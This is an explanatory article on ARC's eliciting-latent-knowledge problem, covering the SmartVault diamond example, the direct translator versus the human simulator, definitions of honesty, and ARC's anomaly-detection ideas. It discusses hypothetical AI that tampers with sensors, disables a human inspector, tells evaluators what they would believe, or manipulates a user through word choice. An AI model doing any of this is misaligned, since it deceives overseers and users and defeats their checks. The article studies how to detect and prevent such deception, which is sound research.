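# Narrow and ambitious elicitation of what an AI model knows

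## The problem of getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report facts that it relies on to do its task but that its users cannot observe or check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that studies how to make powerful AI systems do what people intend, named the problem and set it out in December 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). ARC's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report* (2021), described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic still counted ELK among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, meaning that flawed human judgement can let errors pass unnoticed.

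### A vault, a diamond and a camera

ARC's running example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner cannot operate them well enough to stop a skilled thief, so the owner hands the controls to an AI. The AI is built around a predictor, a model that takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted pictures, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and a search goes through many action sequences to find one whose predicted picture rates well. People don't need to understand the actions themselves, and they couldn't understand the most sophisticated ones.

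This procedure scores the picture, so actions that keep the diamond on its pedestal score well, but so do actions that let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, Alexander (2022) has the thief tape a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. He stresses that the AI could easily have stopped the thief and was not outwitted. Training had rewarded the AI for good ratings, and the photograph gets a good rating.

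Suppose a plan swaps the diamond for a fake, and the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a normal picture. Without the fake, the same theft would leave an empty pedestal on camera, so a predictor that tracked the theft but not the fake would wrongly predict an empty pedestal. Something in the predictor's computation must therefore reflect the presence of the fake, and this is the sense in which Christiano and colleagues say the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They don't define knowledge formally, but their informal criteria include that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact and that the model does better at its task because of this. The argument is weaker for a predictor that has only learned a correlation between certain actions and normal pictures, and ARC grants that real models may use such shortcuts. The argument also doesn't establish what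 form the representation takes. It could be a single variable, or a pattern spread across the whole network that no person would recognise as "fake diamond".

The owner could add more cameras, perhaps with each one watching the others, or send in a guard to look. ARC thinks such precautions are sensible but does not want to depend on them, because they may fail once the plans become sophisticated enough, and nobody can say in advance when that will be. A human inspector can be defeated like any other sensor, since in the worst case the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself. ARC also dislikes having the owner keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI while that AI keeps searching for plans that get around them. If AI that picks plans people cannot follow works very well, ARC expects strong incentives for someone to build it, even if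 others refuse to.

### One predictor and two possible reporters

ARC's alternative is to ask the model. Developers give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and learns to answer questions in ordinary language. If the reporter answers "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the evaluators can reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. The question is about a diamond, which people understand, rather than what the AI is trying to do.

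The reporter has to learn from examples, and people can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand. The simple training strategy therefore uses episodes in which a weak AI operates the vault. People can follow everything it does from the video and the list of actions, and if it tampers with a camera, it does so blatantly. People answer questions about these episodes, and the reporter learns to match their answers. The developers hope that it will still answer honestly when a stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer follow what happens. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight. The predictor has already worked out what is going on, so translating its conclusions into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

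To show how the hope could fail, they assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows connect variables and each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. Each has its own ontology, the set of concepts it uses to represent the world. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

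Two quite different reporters could come out of the training:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond, and checks which of the person's options that position falls under.
- The **human simulator** takes from the predictor only the video and the actions, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

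Take the question "Is the diamond in the room?" in four cases, three from training and one from later use.

| Case | Camera picture | What the predictor represents | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a door shuts in the robber's face | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Training: the robber walks out with the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | Diamond in the robber's bag | No | No |
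| Training: the robber takes the diamond and tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | A photograph with its edges showing | Diamond gone, photograph on lens | No | No |
| Later use: a plan nobody can follow swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond gone, fake on pedestal | No | Yes |

In the three training cases, both reporters give answers that match the labels. They therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and more examples of the same kind would not distinguish them. In the fourth case they give opposite answers. If training has produced the human simulator, the owner still has the original problem, because a search for plans that get good answers from it will again favour plans that fool people.

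Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse. If a person labels a clever theft "diamond safe", training rewards the human simulator for repeating the mistake and penalizes the direct translator for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, partly because the problem looks hard enough without errors.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of both observations in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their setting, an agent answers questions and an evaluator rewards whatever answer it considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, then every agent that performs optimally by the evaluator's standard, both in training and outside it, simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator,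 provided the training strategy does not favor some agents over others that do equally well on the training cases. They illustrate this with a model that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. "Is this code correct?" and "Would the engineer call this code correct?" have the same answer throughout training, but different answers for code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find.

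The second theorem is narrower than the title suggests. It shows that strategies based on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, but not how often they would fail. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers share the same variables, which sets aside the differences in ontology that worried ARC. The theorem leaves room for methods that look inside the model or otherwise favour one reporter over the other. Attempts to solve the problem have used these methods, from ARC's own penalties on complicated or slow reporters to the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which steers a model towards explaining facts and away from imitating what people write.

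*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) extends ARC's two names from the diamond example to language models, where the worry is that a model internally tracks the truth while its outputs suit whatever an evaluator can currently see.

### Honesty and truthfulness

The direct translator is honest, which is a different thing from being right. Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate three properties of an AI system, which in their strictest form are:

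- honest: if the system states S, it believes S;
- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true;
- undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore also truthful, but an honest system can still say something false. Suppose a fake is so good that the predictor itself mistakes it for the diamond. The direct translator then answers "yes", which is honest but false. Eliciting latent knowledge requires only honesty, since no reporter can pass on what the predictor has missed. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, makes the same distinction. It measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the facts.

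Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the most probable one according to the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent observes. An agent is honest only if all its answers are honest under every change of circumstances. By this standard the human simulator is a dishonest reporter, even though each answer it gives in the three training cases above is honest. They also prove that in suitable environments an agent above some threshold of capability is truthful exactly when it is honest, provided it is in a position to guess correctly. This explains the appeal of rewarding true answers to get honest ones, but it does not fix the simple strategy, because evaluators can still reward true answers only about what they understand.

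Evans and colleagues doubt that honesty is enough as a public standard for AI. A system under pressure both to be honest and to say something false can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. ARC's set-up offers some protection, because a solution has to leave the predictor about as good at its original task, and a predictor with false beliefs about the vault would tend to be worse at predicting what the camera will show. A more basic difficulty is finding out what the model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has no working definition where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

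Some philosophers think honesty requires more than saying what one believes. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) borrows an example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. That is true, and she believes it, but she had a date with him the night before. On the paper's account, an honest act gives the other person reason to trust the speaker to cooperate, so a speaker can be dishonest by being less informative than the exchange requires. A reporter could say what it believes in answer to every question and still fall short of this standard. ARC did not try to settle what honesty is. For the SmartVault, it is enough for the reporter to say what it believes, because the owner has asked whether the diamond is there and the predictor's computation contains the answer.

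### How ARC decides that a proposal has failed

ARC rejected the simple strategy by reasoning about how it could fail, without anyone having observed a reporter become a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues structure this reasoning as a game, played on paper, between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, here one in which the predictor and the person use different Bayes nets. The builder says which reporter training should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad one that it could produce instead. The builder may then argue that the breaker's story is implausible or contradicts itself. If that argument fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

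One plausible story of failure is enough to reject a method, even if it is unlikely in practice, but the bad answer in the story has to be clearly wrong. ARC uses such a strict rule mainly because it fears that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. The rule also speeds up research, since thinking of one way for an algorithm to fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in general. In *My research methodology*, Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy for which no such story can be found at 25 to 50 percent.

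Stories can also fail. Christiano describes one in which an AI predicts everything by simulating physics at a very low level. This turned out to be impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He replaced it with a less extreme version, in which the AI's model is lower-level than ours or alien to us, and the original difficulty came back.

A counterexample in this game shows that a failure is possible, not that it is likely. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* argues that whenever a model is trained by feedback, the feedback may fit the behaviour people want but will also fit an exact model of the process that produces it, so feedback cannot rule that model out. A commenter on the post objected that researchers who keep assuming speculative dangers will end up in a small and contorted corner of the possible solutions. The commenter would rather ask under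 what conditions a model does come to represent its own feedback process, and run experiments to find out. The post's author replied that the builder is free to make that kind of argument. The reply is a fair defence of the rules, but the objection still matters for how to read ARC's results, which showed that nothing in the simple strategy prevents a human simulator but left open whether ordinary training would produce one.

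ARC limited this work to a narrow version of the problem, in which a reporter fails only if it gives an unambiguously wrong answer to a straightforward question about the world despite knowing better. ARC claimed that there is a good chance that solving this version would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, and that it is the sensible place to start even if safety turns out to require solving a more ambitious version.

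## What counts as narrow elicitation

Christiano and colleagues define narrow elicitation as getting answers to questions that the person asking already understands, when the right answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had really happened. The definition excludes cases where the difficulty is what a word means, and it excludes explaining new concepts. A reporter also does not fail at narrow elicitation by omitting important events that people don't understand and can't ask about.

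Narrow elicitation covers only cases that would be clear to anyone who knew what had really happened. The SmartVault is such a case. Its owner, looking at a normal picture, may lack the information to tell whether the diamond is there, but anyone who had watched the thief swap it for a fake would have no doubt. A half-carved block of marble falls outside narrow elicitation, because a visitor can inspect every inch of it and still not know whether to call it a statue.

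### What a solution has to achieve

ARC's problem statement starts from a model that somebody would train anyway, with no thought of eliciting knowledge. There is an architecture M, a loss function ℒ, and an algorithm that looks for parameters θ that make the loss ℒ(M_θ) small. The model might predict video, as in the vault, but it might also predict the labels people give to images, or act in an environment for reward. A solution supplies a modified architecture that does everything M does and then answers a question Q in natural language. It also supplies a training procedure that uses about as much computation as the original. The trained model has to meet three conditions:

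1. It runs in about the same time as the original model.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about the same as the original's.
3. When somebody asks it a question Q, it gives an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than some other answer A′.

Without the first two conditions, a developer could meet the third with a predictor so weak that it has no knowledge worth eliciting, or one so slow that nobody would use it.

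The third condition rules out certain answers without requiring the best one. A wrong answer passes if the model doesn't know a better one, and either answer passes if it is unclear whether the concept applies. A reporter that answered "I can't tell" to everything would presumably fail, because "no" is a better answer when the predictor represents the diamond as stolen.

ARC suggests training reporters with the same comparison, giving an answer a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than an alternative and 0 otherwise. This comparison is harder to make when the answers are probabilities. Suppose the reporter gives a 10 percent chance that the diamond stays in the room, and it stays. That one outcome hardly shows that 10 percent was unambiguously worse than 90 percent, so training would almost never penalize a forecast. ARC avoids this by sampling one specific version of events from the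 predictor's range of possible outcomes and having the reporter answer about that version, in which the diamond is either in the room or not.

### When an answer is a clear failure

In ARC's builder-breaker game, the breaker wins by describing a case in which the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer, and knew the answer was wrong.

The model understands the question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. For example, if it can predict whether people would still call a diamond "in the room" when someone has hidden it inside the wall, and can do the same for other odd cases, then misunderstanding the phrase can't explain a wrong answer.

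An unambiguously wrong answer is usually about a central example of something concrete. ARC contrasts two ways of robbing the vault undetected. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the real one is a central example of robbery, but replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years is not.

A question can be narrow even if the owner couldn't follow how the robbery happened. In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's announcement, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three authors, imagines a robber with technology so novel that the AI could not explain it to the owner with any reasonable amount of effort. The owner would still understand "the diamond is no longer in the room", so whether the diamond is there remains a narrow question.

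The breaker's case that the model knew an event happened is strongest when the model correctly predicts the event's observable consequences but its reporter answers that the event didn't happen.

Commenters pressed ARC on what "unambiguous" means. Mark Xu, another author, explained that the state of the world should always settle the question, even if the person's observations would not, for instance because microscopic robots filter what they see. Ramana Kumar replied that the two kinds of ambiguity looked the same to him. He thought the answer would depend on which observations count, since a person who may make any observation could disable the robots first and then look. ARC answered that it had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but that examples are easy to construct. In a toy world simple enough to understand completely, we can see exactly which features lead people to believe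 what they do about diamonds. Those features can be plainly absent even if nothing a person could do would reveal their absence. This answers Kumar for toy worlds, and it gives some reason to think that the idea makes sense in our world, where nobody can list the features.

A related worry is that people may reach different verdicts depending on how they learn the facts. The narrow definition can allow for much of this variation. If a person would defensibly agree with the reporter after some fair presentation of the facts, the reporter's answer may be poor, but it isn't unambiguously wrong.

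### Signs that a model knows

"Know" is the hardest word to define. Christiano and colleagues list seven signs that together strongly suggest a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. In the table, the question Q is "Has someone replaced the diamond with a fake?", the reporter's answer A is "no", and the better answer A′ is "yes".

| Sign of knowledge | In the vault |
|---|---|
| The question is plainly about something in the real world, both here and in the relevant training examples | It is about whether there is a fake on the pedestal |
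| A and A′ are very different answers | "No" and "yes" (two estimates of a quantity would have to differ by much more than the uncertainty about it) |
| The thing in question has observable effects, which people roughly understand | A fake makes the pedestal look full after a theft |
| The model understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly where people can judge correctly | It can predict what people would say about imaginary fakes, and it reports clumsy ones |
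| The model's best output depends on the thing in question | After a theft, the right picture shows a full pedestal if there is a fake and an empty one if there isn't |
| Some feature of the model's computation robustly tracks the thing, and the model has a lower loss because of this | A pattern in the network goes with fakes and improves the predicted pictures |
| On this particular input, the same feature makes the output much better than it would be in a world where A was the right answer | The predictor shows a full pedestal, which is correct only because the thief left a fake |

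The last sign ties the knowledge to the case at hand, since a model might track fakes in general and still have got this one picture right by luck. This sign suits some questions better than others. A perfect fake looks just like the diamond, so on its own the answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" makes no difference to the picture. It matters only in combination with the rest of the plan. If the thief takes the diamond, something else must be making the pedestal look full. ARC infers the answer about the diamond from the model's knowledge of the fake. A model that predicts a full pedestal because a convincing fake will be on it very likely understands that the real diamond is gone.

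ARC does not offer these signs as a definition. It does not think a model needs to show all seven to know something, and it has no way to test for them in an arbitrary model. It also allows that a model might show all of them and still intuitively not know something, in which case the builder would have to argue the point. ARC thinks it can work without a definition because every proposal so far has failed in cases where nobody would seriously dispute that the model knew. It expects to have made real progress by the time a proposal's failures depend on what "know" means. It doesn't expect a formal definition until someone has solved the problem, and will rely on human judgement until then.

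This is a reasonable way to reject proposals, because one clear failure is enough. It is less useful for accepting them, because somebody who wants to deploy a system needs to know that no clear failures remain, and a general definition of a clear failure would help with that.

A general account must settle which pattern inside a model counts as its belief about the diamond. The post *two challenges for elk* discusses how hard it is to distinguish a model's beliefs from its other representations. For example, a predictor that forecasts a guard's actions has to represent what the guard thinks about the diamond, and in ordinary episodes the guard's opinion tracks the diamond's location very well. ARC's requirement that the feature track the truth robustly should exclude the guard's opinion, which is wrong whenever someone fools the guard, but the developers may have been fooled in those episodes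 too.

A model can also give a clearly wrong answer without knowing any better. *Is ELK enough?* describes cases where the diamond's position is unambiguous and the plan contains all the information needed to find it. With some reasonable predictor designs, even a direct translator would still answer "yes" wherever the diamond was. If such a predictor does not represent the diamond's real position at all, its reporter has not failed in ARC's sense, even though the owner has lost the diamond.

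### Telling the normal cause from its rivals

ARC cares about the vault because it stands for a larger problem. Suppose a powerful AI predicts a future in which people look safe and seem to have the kind of lives they want. Someone watching the predicted video will naturally explain it by supposing that the AI met people's needs, that they went on living normally, and that working sensors recorded this. Christiano and colleagues list other histories that would produce the same video:

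- The data does not come from the camera.
- The light detectors in the camera have failed.
- The camera works, but it points at a moving picture of a person.
- The camera points at automata that someone has built to look like people.
- There are real people in front of the camera, but they are actors whom someone has trained to look happy.
- The original people are still there, but tiny computers control some of their neurons.

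The list ranges from interference with the wiring to interference with the brain, and ARC does not regard it as complete. In each case, the scene looks normal only because someone has worked to make it look that way. A fake video could show almost anything, so it shows people going about their ordinary business only if someone has tried hard to get it right. A brain under outside control could also produce a much wider range of behaviour than usual, and it behaves normally because whoever controls it is imitating the person.

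ARC's central requirement is that the reporter should let people distinguish the history they expect from any of these alternatives, though it need not say which alternative is true. Suppose a kidnapper takes a man away and leaves a double in his place, and someone asks why the man on camera looks the same as the one who was there yesterday. The answer "He is an ordinary person, and people don't change much in a day" is clearly wrong. A full account of the kidnapping would be a good answer, as would "something beyond your understanding happened", and ARC would even accept "it just happened by chance".

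The last two answers are acceptable partly because the evaluators are deciding whether to reject a plan, and for that it is enough to learn that the normal explanation is false. A full account might involve technologies they have no concepts for, so a reporter that had to give one would be doing the explaining that the narrow definition leaves out. ARC also uses "chance" in a special sense, to mean everything that the person does not model and treats as noise, even if somebody planned it.

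The word should still alarm people in a case like this. It is absurdly unlikely that a stranger would look exactly like yesterday's man by chance, so an evaluator who hears that explanation has good reason to reject the plan. A reply to the Alignment Research Center's announcement describes what is lost in translating between two models of the world as noise, "perhaps very surprising noise".

Even if a model answers this way about the cause, a false answer about the outcome is still a failure. ARC expects a solution to distinguish a future in which people are safe from one in which everyone is dead but cameras show happy people, even if nobody understands how either came about.

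Late in 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed a possible way to meet the requirement. Researchers would first collect cases in which they are confident that the diamond stayed in the vault, and explain why the model predicts in these cases that the cameras will show it. For a new case, they would then check whether the diamond appears for the same reason. The method depends on a picture of a diamond being a very specific pattern. It takes millions of pixels, the views from different cameras have to agree, and the diamond has to keep its position and appearance over time. The normal explanation is that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

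A robber might be fast enough to swap the diamond for a replica between two frames of the video. The image would stay the same, but only because the robber noted what the diamond looked like and made something that reflects light the same way, so the normal explanation would no longer hold. ARC argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test. Normally the atoms keep their arrangement because small disturbances are too weak to dislodge them. Here the disturbance is enormous, and the robber designed it to preserve the arrangement. ARC suggests that if a robber's action left the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we could define that action as not stealing the diamond.

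### ARC's border cases

ARC thinks research should mostly ignore cases where the correct answer is unclear and look for unambiguous failures. Christiano and colleagues still discuss a few unclear cases to show what they have in mind. In most of these, there is no clear answer to what something is, but an explanation of why it looks as it does can still be clearly wrong.

In the first case, Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7", ultimately because tiny machines in his brain altered the electrical field in one of his neurons. If Alice asks the reporter why Bob picked 7, it may answer "randomness". She never expected a better explanation, and she knows no more about the detailed chemistry of neurons than about the chemistry of tiny machines, so ARC treats her ignorance of both the same way.

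Then Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". This time she has an explanation, which is that Bob knows this and is inclined to answer honestly. Her explanation corresponds to something real in Bob's brain, the usual mechanism by which he recalls facts and reports them, even if nobody knows how it works. Suppose someone has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that works out the answer and makes his neurons produce it. The reporter would then be clearly wrong to answer "because he learned it in school", but ARC's general rule would allow "for reasons beyond your understanding".

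In the next case, an AI describes the world as constantly changing fundamental fields, while people think of solid objects that stay the same. Someone asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" If nothing has happened to the chair, the AI ought to say yes, even though its own description of the world contains no single lasting chair. The idea that it is the same chair is important to the person's understanding because it explains why the chair looks practically identical at 7:05 and 7:06.

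If somebody removed the chair at 7:05 and put an identical one in its place, it would be clearly wrong to answer that it looks the same because it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it. It looks the same because someone chose the replacement carefully. The answer would be equally wrong if someone had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute. Whether the result is "the same chair" is more debatable in that case, but something still happened to it.

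The ship of Theseus is a puzzle about a ship whose parts are replaced one by one until none of the originals is left. Philosophers dispute whether it is still the same ship. ARC accepts either answer, but it wants the reporter to be right about why the ship still looks the same, which is that people who repair a ship tend to choose parts like the old ones. This explanation differs from the one for an undisturbed chair, and from the ship looking the same by chance or for reasons no one can understand. The same approach helps with the thief who replaces the diamond's atoms over many years. People may disagree about whether this is robbery, but "nothing has happened to the diamond" is false.

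A harder case is one where people believe bad air, or miasma, causes the flu, while their AI represents the viruses that really cause it. Narrow elicitation doesn't require the AI to teach them about germs or to explain what it believes about miasma. ARC says it would never accept a wrong answer about miasma as a compelling counterexample, because the human theory isn't rich enough to support unambiguous statements. Working out what the AI should say would be a task for philosophy rather than machine learning.

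ARC thinks some answers would be better than others. If ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only way people can explain such a cluster, the AI should say that miasma was present, because "miasma" is their word for the real cause of the cluster. If instead a terrorist found the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the AI should not say that miasma was present, because the poisoning only happens to produce the same pattern.

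The first of these answers is odd, since miasma does not exist. It shows that ARC wants a translation to treat the person's word as referring to whatever plays that role in the world, even when the theory behind the word is false. This makes no difference for "diamond", because our theory of diamonds is good enough.

In the last case, somebody asks an AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. ARC doesn't think the reporter has to answer "Is that really a strawberry?" correctly, because it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. But the reporter should still be able to answer questions about where the object came from. If the AI assembled it by means that people can't understand, the reporter may answer "the atoms happened to come together as a strawberry" or "something beyond your understanding happened", but not "someone picked it from a strawberry plant", which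 is clearly wrong.

A person who wanted a natural strawberry could also ask where the plant it grew on came from, since the AI might have manufactured that too, with the correct DNA. An ordinary plant grew from the seed of an earlier one, so the person could keep tracing its ancestry back to a plant that existed before the AI had done anything unusual and was undoubtedly a strawberry plant. ARC contrasts this with approaches that try to learn which patterns of atoms are strawberries. Researchers working on ontology identification, the problem of mapping an AI's concepts onto ours, often stressed such edge cases because they wanted a translation robust enough to judge actions that take the world into unfamiliar states.

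Asking about origins works well for someone who wants the natural fruit, but is less useful to someone who wants one made from scratch. The reporter's answer can confirm that the object has an unusual origin, which that person already knew, but it need not show whether the AI did a good job.

### How stable the line is

ARC's treatment of brains looks inconsistent at first. ARC says people need to be able to detect a history in which tiny computers control people's neurons. Yet when tiny machines influence Bob's choice of a number, the reporter may call it randomness. ARC also would not ask to be warned about machines that fill someone's neurons and could influence them but currently aren't doing much.

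The verdicts follow from one rule, that a reporter must not confirm a person's explanation if it knows the explanation is false. Alice has an explanation for hearing "Paris", and the machine makes it false, but she has no explanation for hearing "7" that the machines could make false. Someone watching a friend go through an ordinary day has plenty of explanations, such as that she went to the kitchen because she was hungry and phoned her brother because she misses him. If computers are steering her, these explanations are false, and a reporter that confirms them has clearly failed. Machines that do nothing leave all the explanations true, so the mere presence of machines does not matter.

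A line that depends on whether a person has a model of the cause can move when the same person asks about a different pattern. Alice needs no explanation for a single 7. But suppose she asks for ten numbers, and together they are the combination of her safe. She expects random numbers to have nothing to do with her safe, so "randomness" would now be a false explanation, or at least a very surprising one, even though the machines might have worked the same way each time. An influence that never produces a pattern Alice would notice stays on the permitted side of the line, so some manipulation can pass as chance.

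The line also differs from person to person. A psychologist with a theory of how people choose "random" numbers may be able to explain Bob's 7 when Alice cannot. ARC partly allows for this when it says that, for a person with a richer model, "something beyond my ken" may be a better answer than "chance". Narrow elicitation therefore depends on what a person understands at the time, and it will cover more as people learn more.

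"Bob knows the capital of France" refers to the usual mechanism of memory, but even for this one person and one question, it is unclear how much of the mechanism can change before the statement becomes false. Few people would say Bob still knows the answer if his brain were hollowed out and a machine put inside, but many might if a medical implant carried signals past an injury. ARC can ignore the many cases in between while it is rejecting proposals, because a breaker can pick the clearest case.

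A method that has to judge every plan cannot ignore them. In its work on normal causes, ARC considers three ways the diamond could go on looking safe: nobody tries to steal it, someone tries and the AI stops them with a clever defence, or someone steals it and tampers with the sensors. If the training cases include no attempted robberies, the method can probably distinguish tampering from a real defence, but it may also distinguish a real defence from an uneventful night. It might then flag a new and effective defence as suspicious, just as it would flag tampering.

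A milder form of the same problem can arise even with familiar events. Suppose the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, with probabilities p₁ to p_N. The researchers don't know which reasons are bad, but they believe the bad ones make up less than some small share ε of the total. ARC proposes trusting any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the total, and flagging a new case if at least one trusted set fails to explain it. Now let ε be one in a billion, and suppose there are a billion equally common, harmless reasons why objects stay where they are. Each reason is rare enough for some trusted set to leave it out, so the method would flag a diamond that stayed put for any one of them. ARC considers such false alarms mild and manageable, for instance by choosing training cases carefully enough to allow a smaller ε.

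To handle the new defence, ARC suggests using more than one sensor. For example, the diamond might sit on a pressure plate in view of a camera. If nobody steals it, or if the AI successfully defends it, the common cause of both normal readings is that the diamond is safe. If a robber tampers with both sensors, the common cause is the robber. A method that looked for the common cause could accept the new defence and still reject the tampering. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

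David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, doubts that this kind of line exists. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he imagines a robber who sends in a swarm of microscopic robots. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond drops back into place before it has left the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that a method could classify this as the diamond staying there "for the usual reason" and still flag tampering. According to him, others at ARC agreed that such outlandish cases would cause false alarms, but expected them to be rarer than he did. He thought a somewhat unfamiliar drilling machine might be enough to cause one. He also questions whether this is a real disagreement, since nobody had anything close to a working algorithm whose errors they could count.

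Matolcsi describes a later idea for drawing the line, which is to treat a plan as suspect if some part of it, carried out alone, would make the sensors disagree. Deleting half the actions from a plan to tamper with the cameras may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. An honest plan to protect the diamond may let the robber succeed if half its actions are deleted, but the cameras will still agree. However, the robber may be trying to tamper with the cameras too. An AI that honestly defends every camera would then look guilty, because half of its defence would leave half the cameras to the robber. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. In a later post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a member of ARC speaking only for himself writes that Matolcsi's account leaves out much of what he and his colleagues now consider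 central to their agenda.

These objections apply to a method that judges a plan only by whether its causes are normal. They do not show that the narrow questions are unclear. After the battle of the swarms, the answer to "Is the diamond still in the vault?" is clearly "yes", and a direct translator would give that answer however strange the defence was.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the Alignment Research Center's announcement, raised a worry that does apply to the questions. What counts as "the same diamond" depends partly on how people think about diamonds, and treating it as simply a fact about the diamond will cause trouble if anything pushes toward cases where the details of that thinking matter. Searching through many plans for ones that get good answers does push toward such cases. The search could settle on a plan that slowly replaces the diamond's atoms, where "yes, the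 diamond is still there" is not clearly wrong, although the thief ends up with every original atom. To catch that plan, the owner would also have to ask whether the diamond looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

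## What ambitious elicitation would add

"Ambitious elicitation" is a loose name for getting what people want from an AI but can't get by asking plain questions about what happened. Christiano and colleagues' example of a more ambitious version of the problem is a reporter that could tell people whether something they wouldn't approve of is influencing their decisions. Others want a reporter that can handle strange cases, or one that can explain ideas nobody has had yet, and a method could meet one of these demands without meeting the others.

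### Five demands

| Demand | Example | What a narrow reporter may do |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in border cases and unfamiliar states of the world | An AI has assembled a red fruit atom by atom. Is it a strawberry? | Give either answer |
| Teaching people concepts they lack | A model forecasts epidemics from a regularity in crowd behaviour that no scientist has described. What is the regularity? | Say who will fall ill and leave the regularity unexplained |
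| Warning people of influence they would reject | An assistant picks wordings that slowly turn a user against her business partner, through psychological effects nobody has discovered. Is anything shaping her opinion in a way she would object to? | Treat the effect of the wording as chance |
| Judging how good an outcome is | A plan leads to a future full of minds unlike any living thing. Is that a good future? | Say whether people are alive and healthy, and give no verdict |
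| Reporting everything the model knows | The vault's predictor represents thousands of events, some of which the owner has no words for. What are they all? | Answer only what the owner asks |

Anyone who demands the right answer about the fruit has to say what would make an answer right. The right answer might be the one botanists would agree on after a long discussion, or whichever one serves the purpose of the question. On the second view, the right answer could be different for a cook and a botanist.

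In the business partner case, everything the assistant says may be true. The harm comes from how it chooses its words, and the user has no theory of wording for that choice to contradict. ARC does not ask its reporter to warn about this kind of harm, and hopes to prevent it by comparing many possible versions of the person's future.

Christiano and colleagues place the question "How good are the consequences of action A?" far outside narrow elicitation. Deciding whether an alien form of life has moral value, for example, might require concepts and a clarity of thought that people don't have now. ARC would leave such questions to people's wiser future selves.

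The demand to know everything, which sounds like the clearest of the five, is meaningful only if the report has to be in terms that people can use. Otherwise, anyone who can read a network's parameters and activations already has, in one sense, everything it knows. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, point out that researchers have a network's exact computation and still don't count this as understanding it.

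### Which demands bring others with them

A complete report in usable terms would have to teach people new concepts, because some of what a powerful model knows may not fit the old ones. It would also include the warning about influence, provided the model represents both the influence and the fact that the person would reject it. But it need not settle borderline cases, because a model can know where every atom of the fruit is and how it got there without representing any fact about whether the word "strawberry" applies. It also need not identify which outcomes are good. A predictor may have to forecast what people will call good, but its training doesn't require it to work out whether they are right.

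Judging outcomes correctly requires more. Suppose a future is good only if the people in it are healthy and free. To judge a very strange future, the AI then has to decide correctly whether "healthy" and "free" apply there. It also has to consider how people were influenced, since a future in which everyone is content may be bad if somebody engineered the contentment. The AI could give its verdict without explaining any of this, but it would have to teach people if they wanted to check the verdict for themselves.

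Warnings of influence also involve some borderline cases, because there is no sharp boundary between honest persuasion and manipulation. But these warnings don't require teaching the user the underlying psychology. She can understand "You would object if you knew how the assistant chooses its words" even if she could never follow that psychology.

Teaching does not imply any of the other four. For example, a model could teach an excellent course in an unknown branch of physics without mentioning that the diamond is gone.

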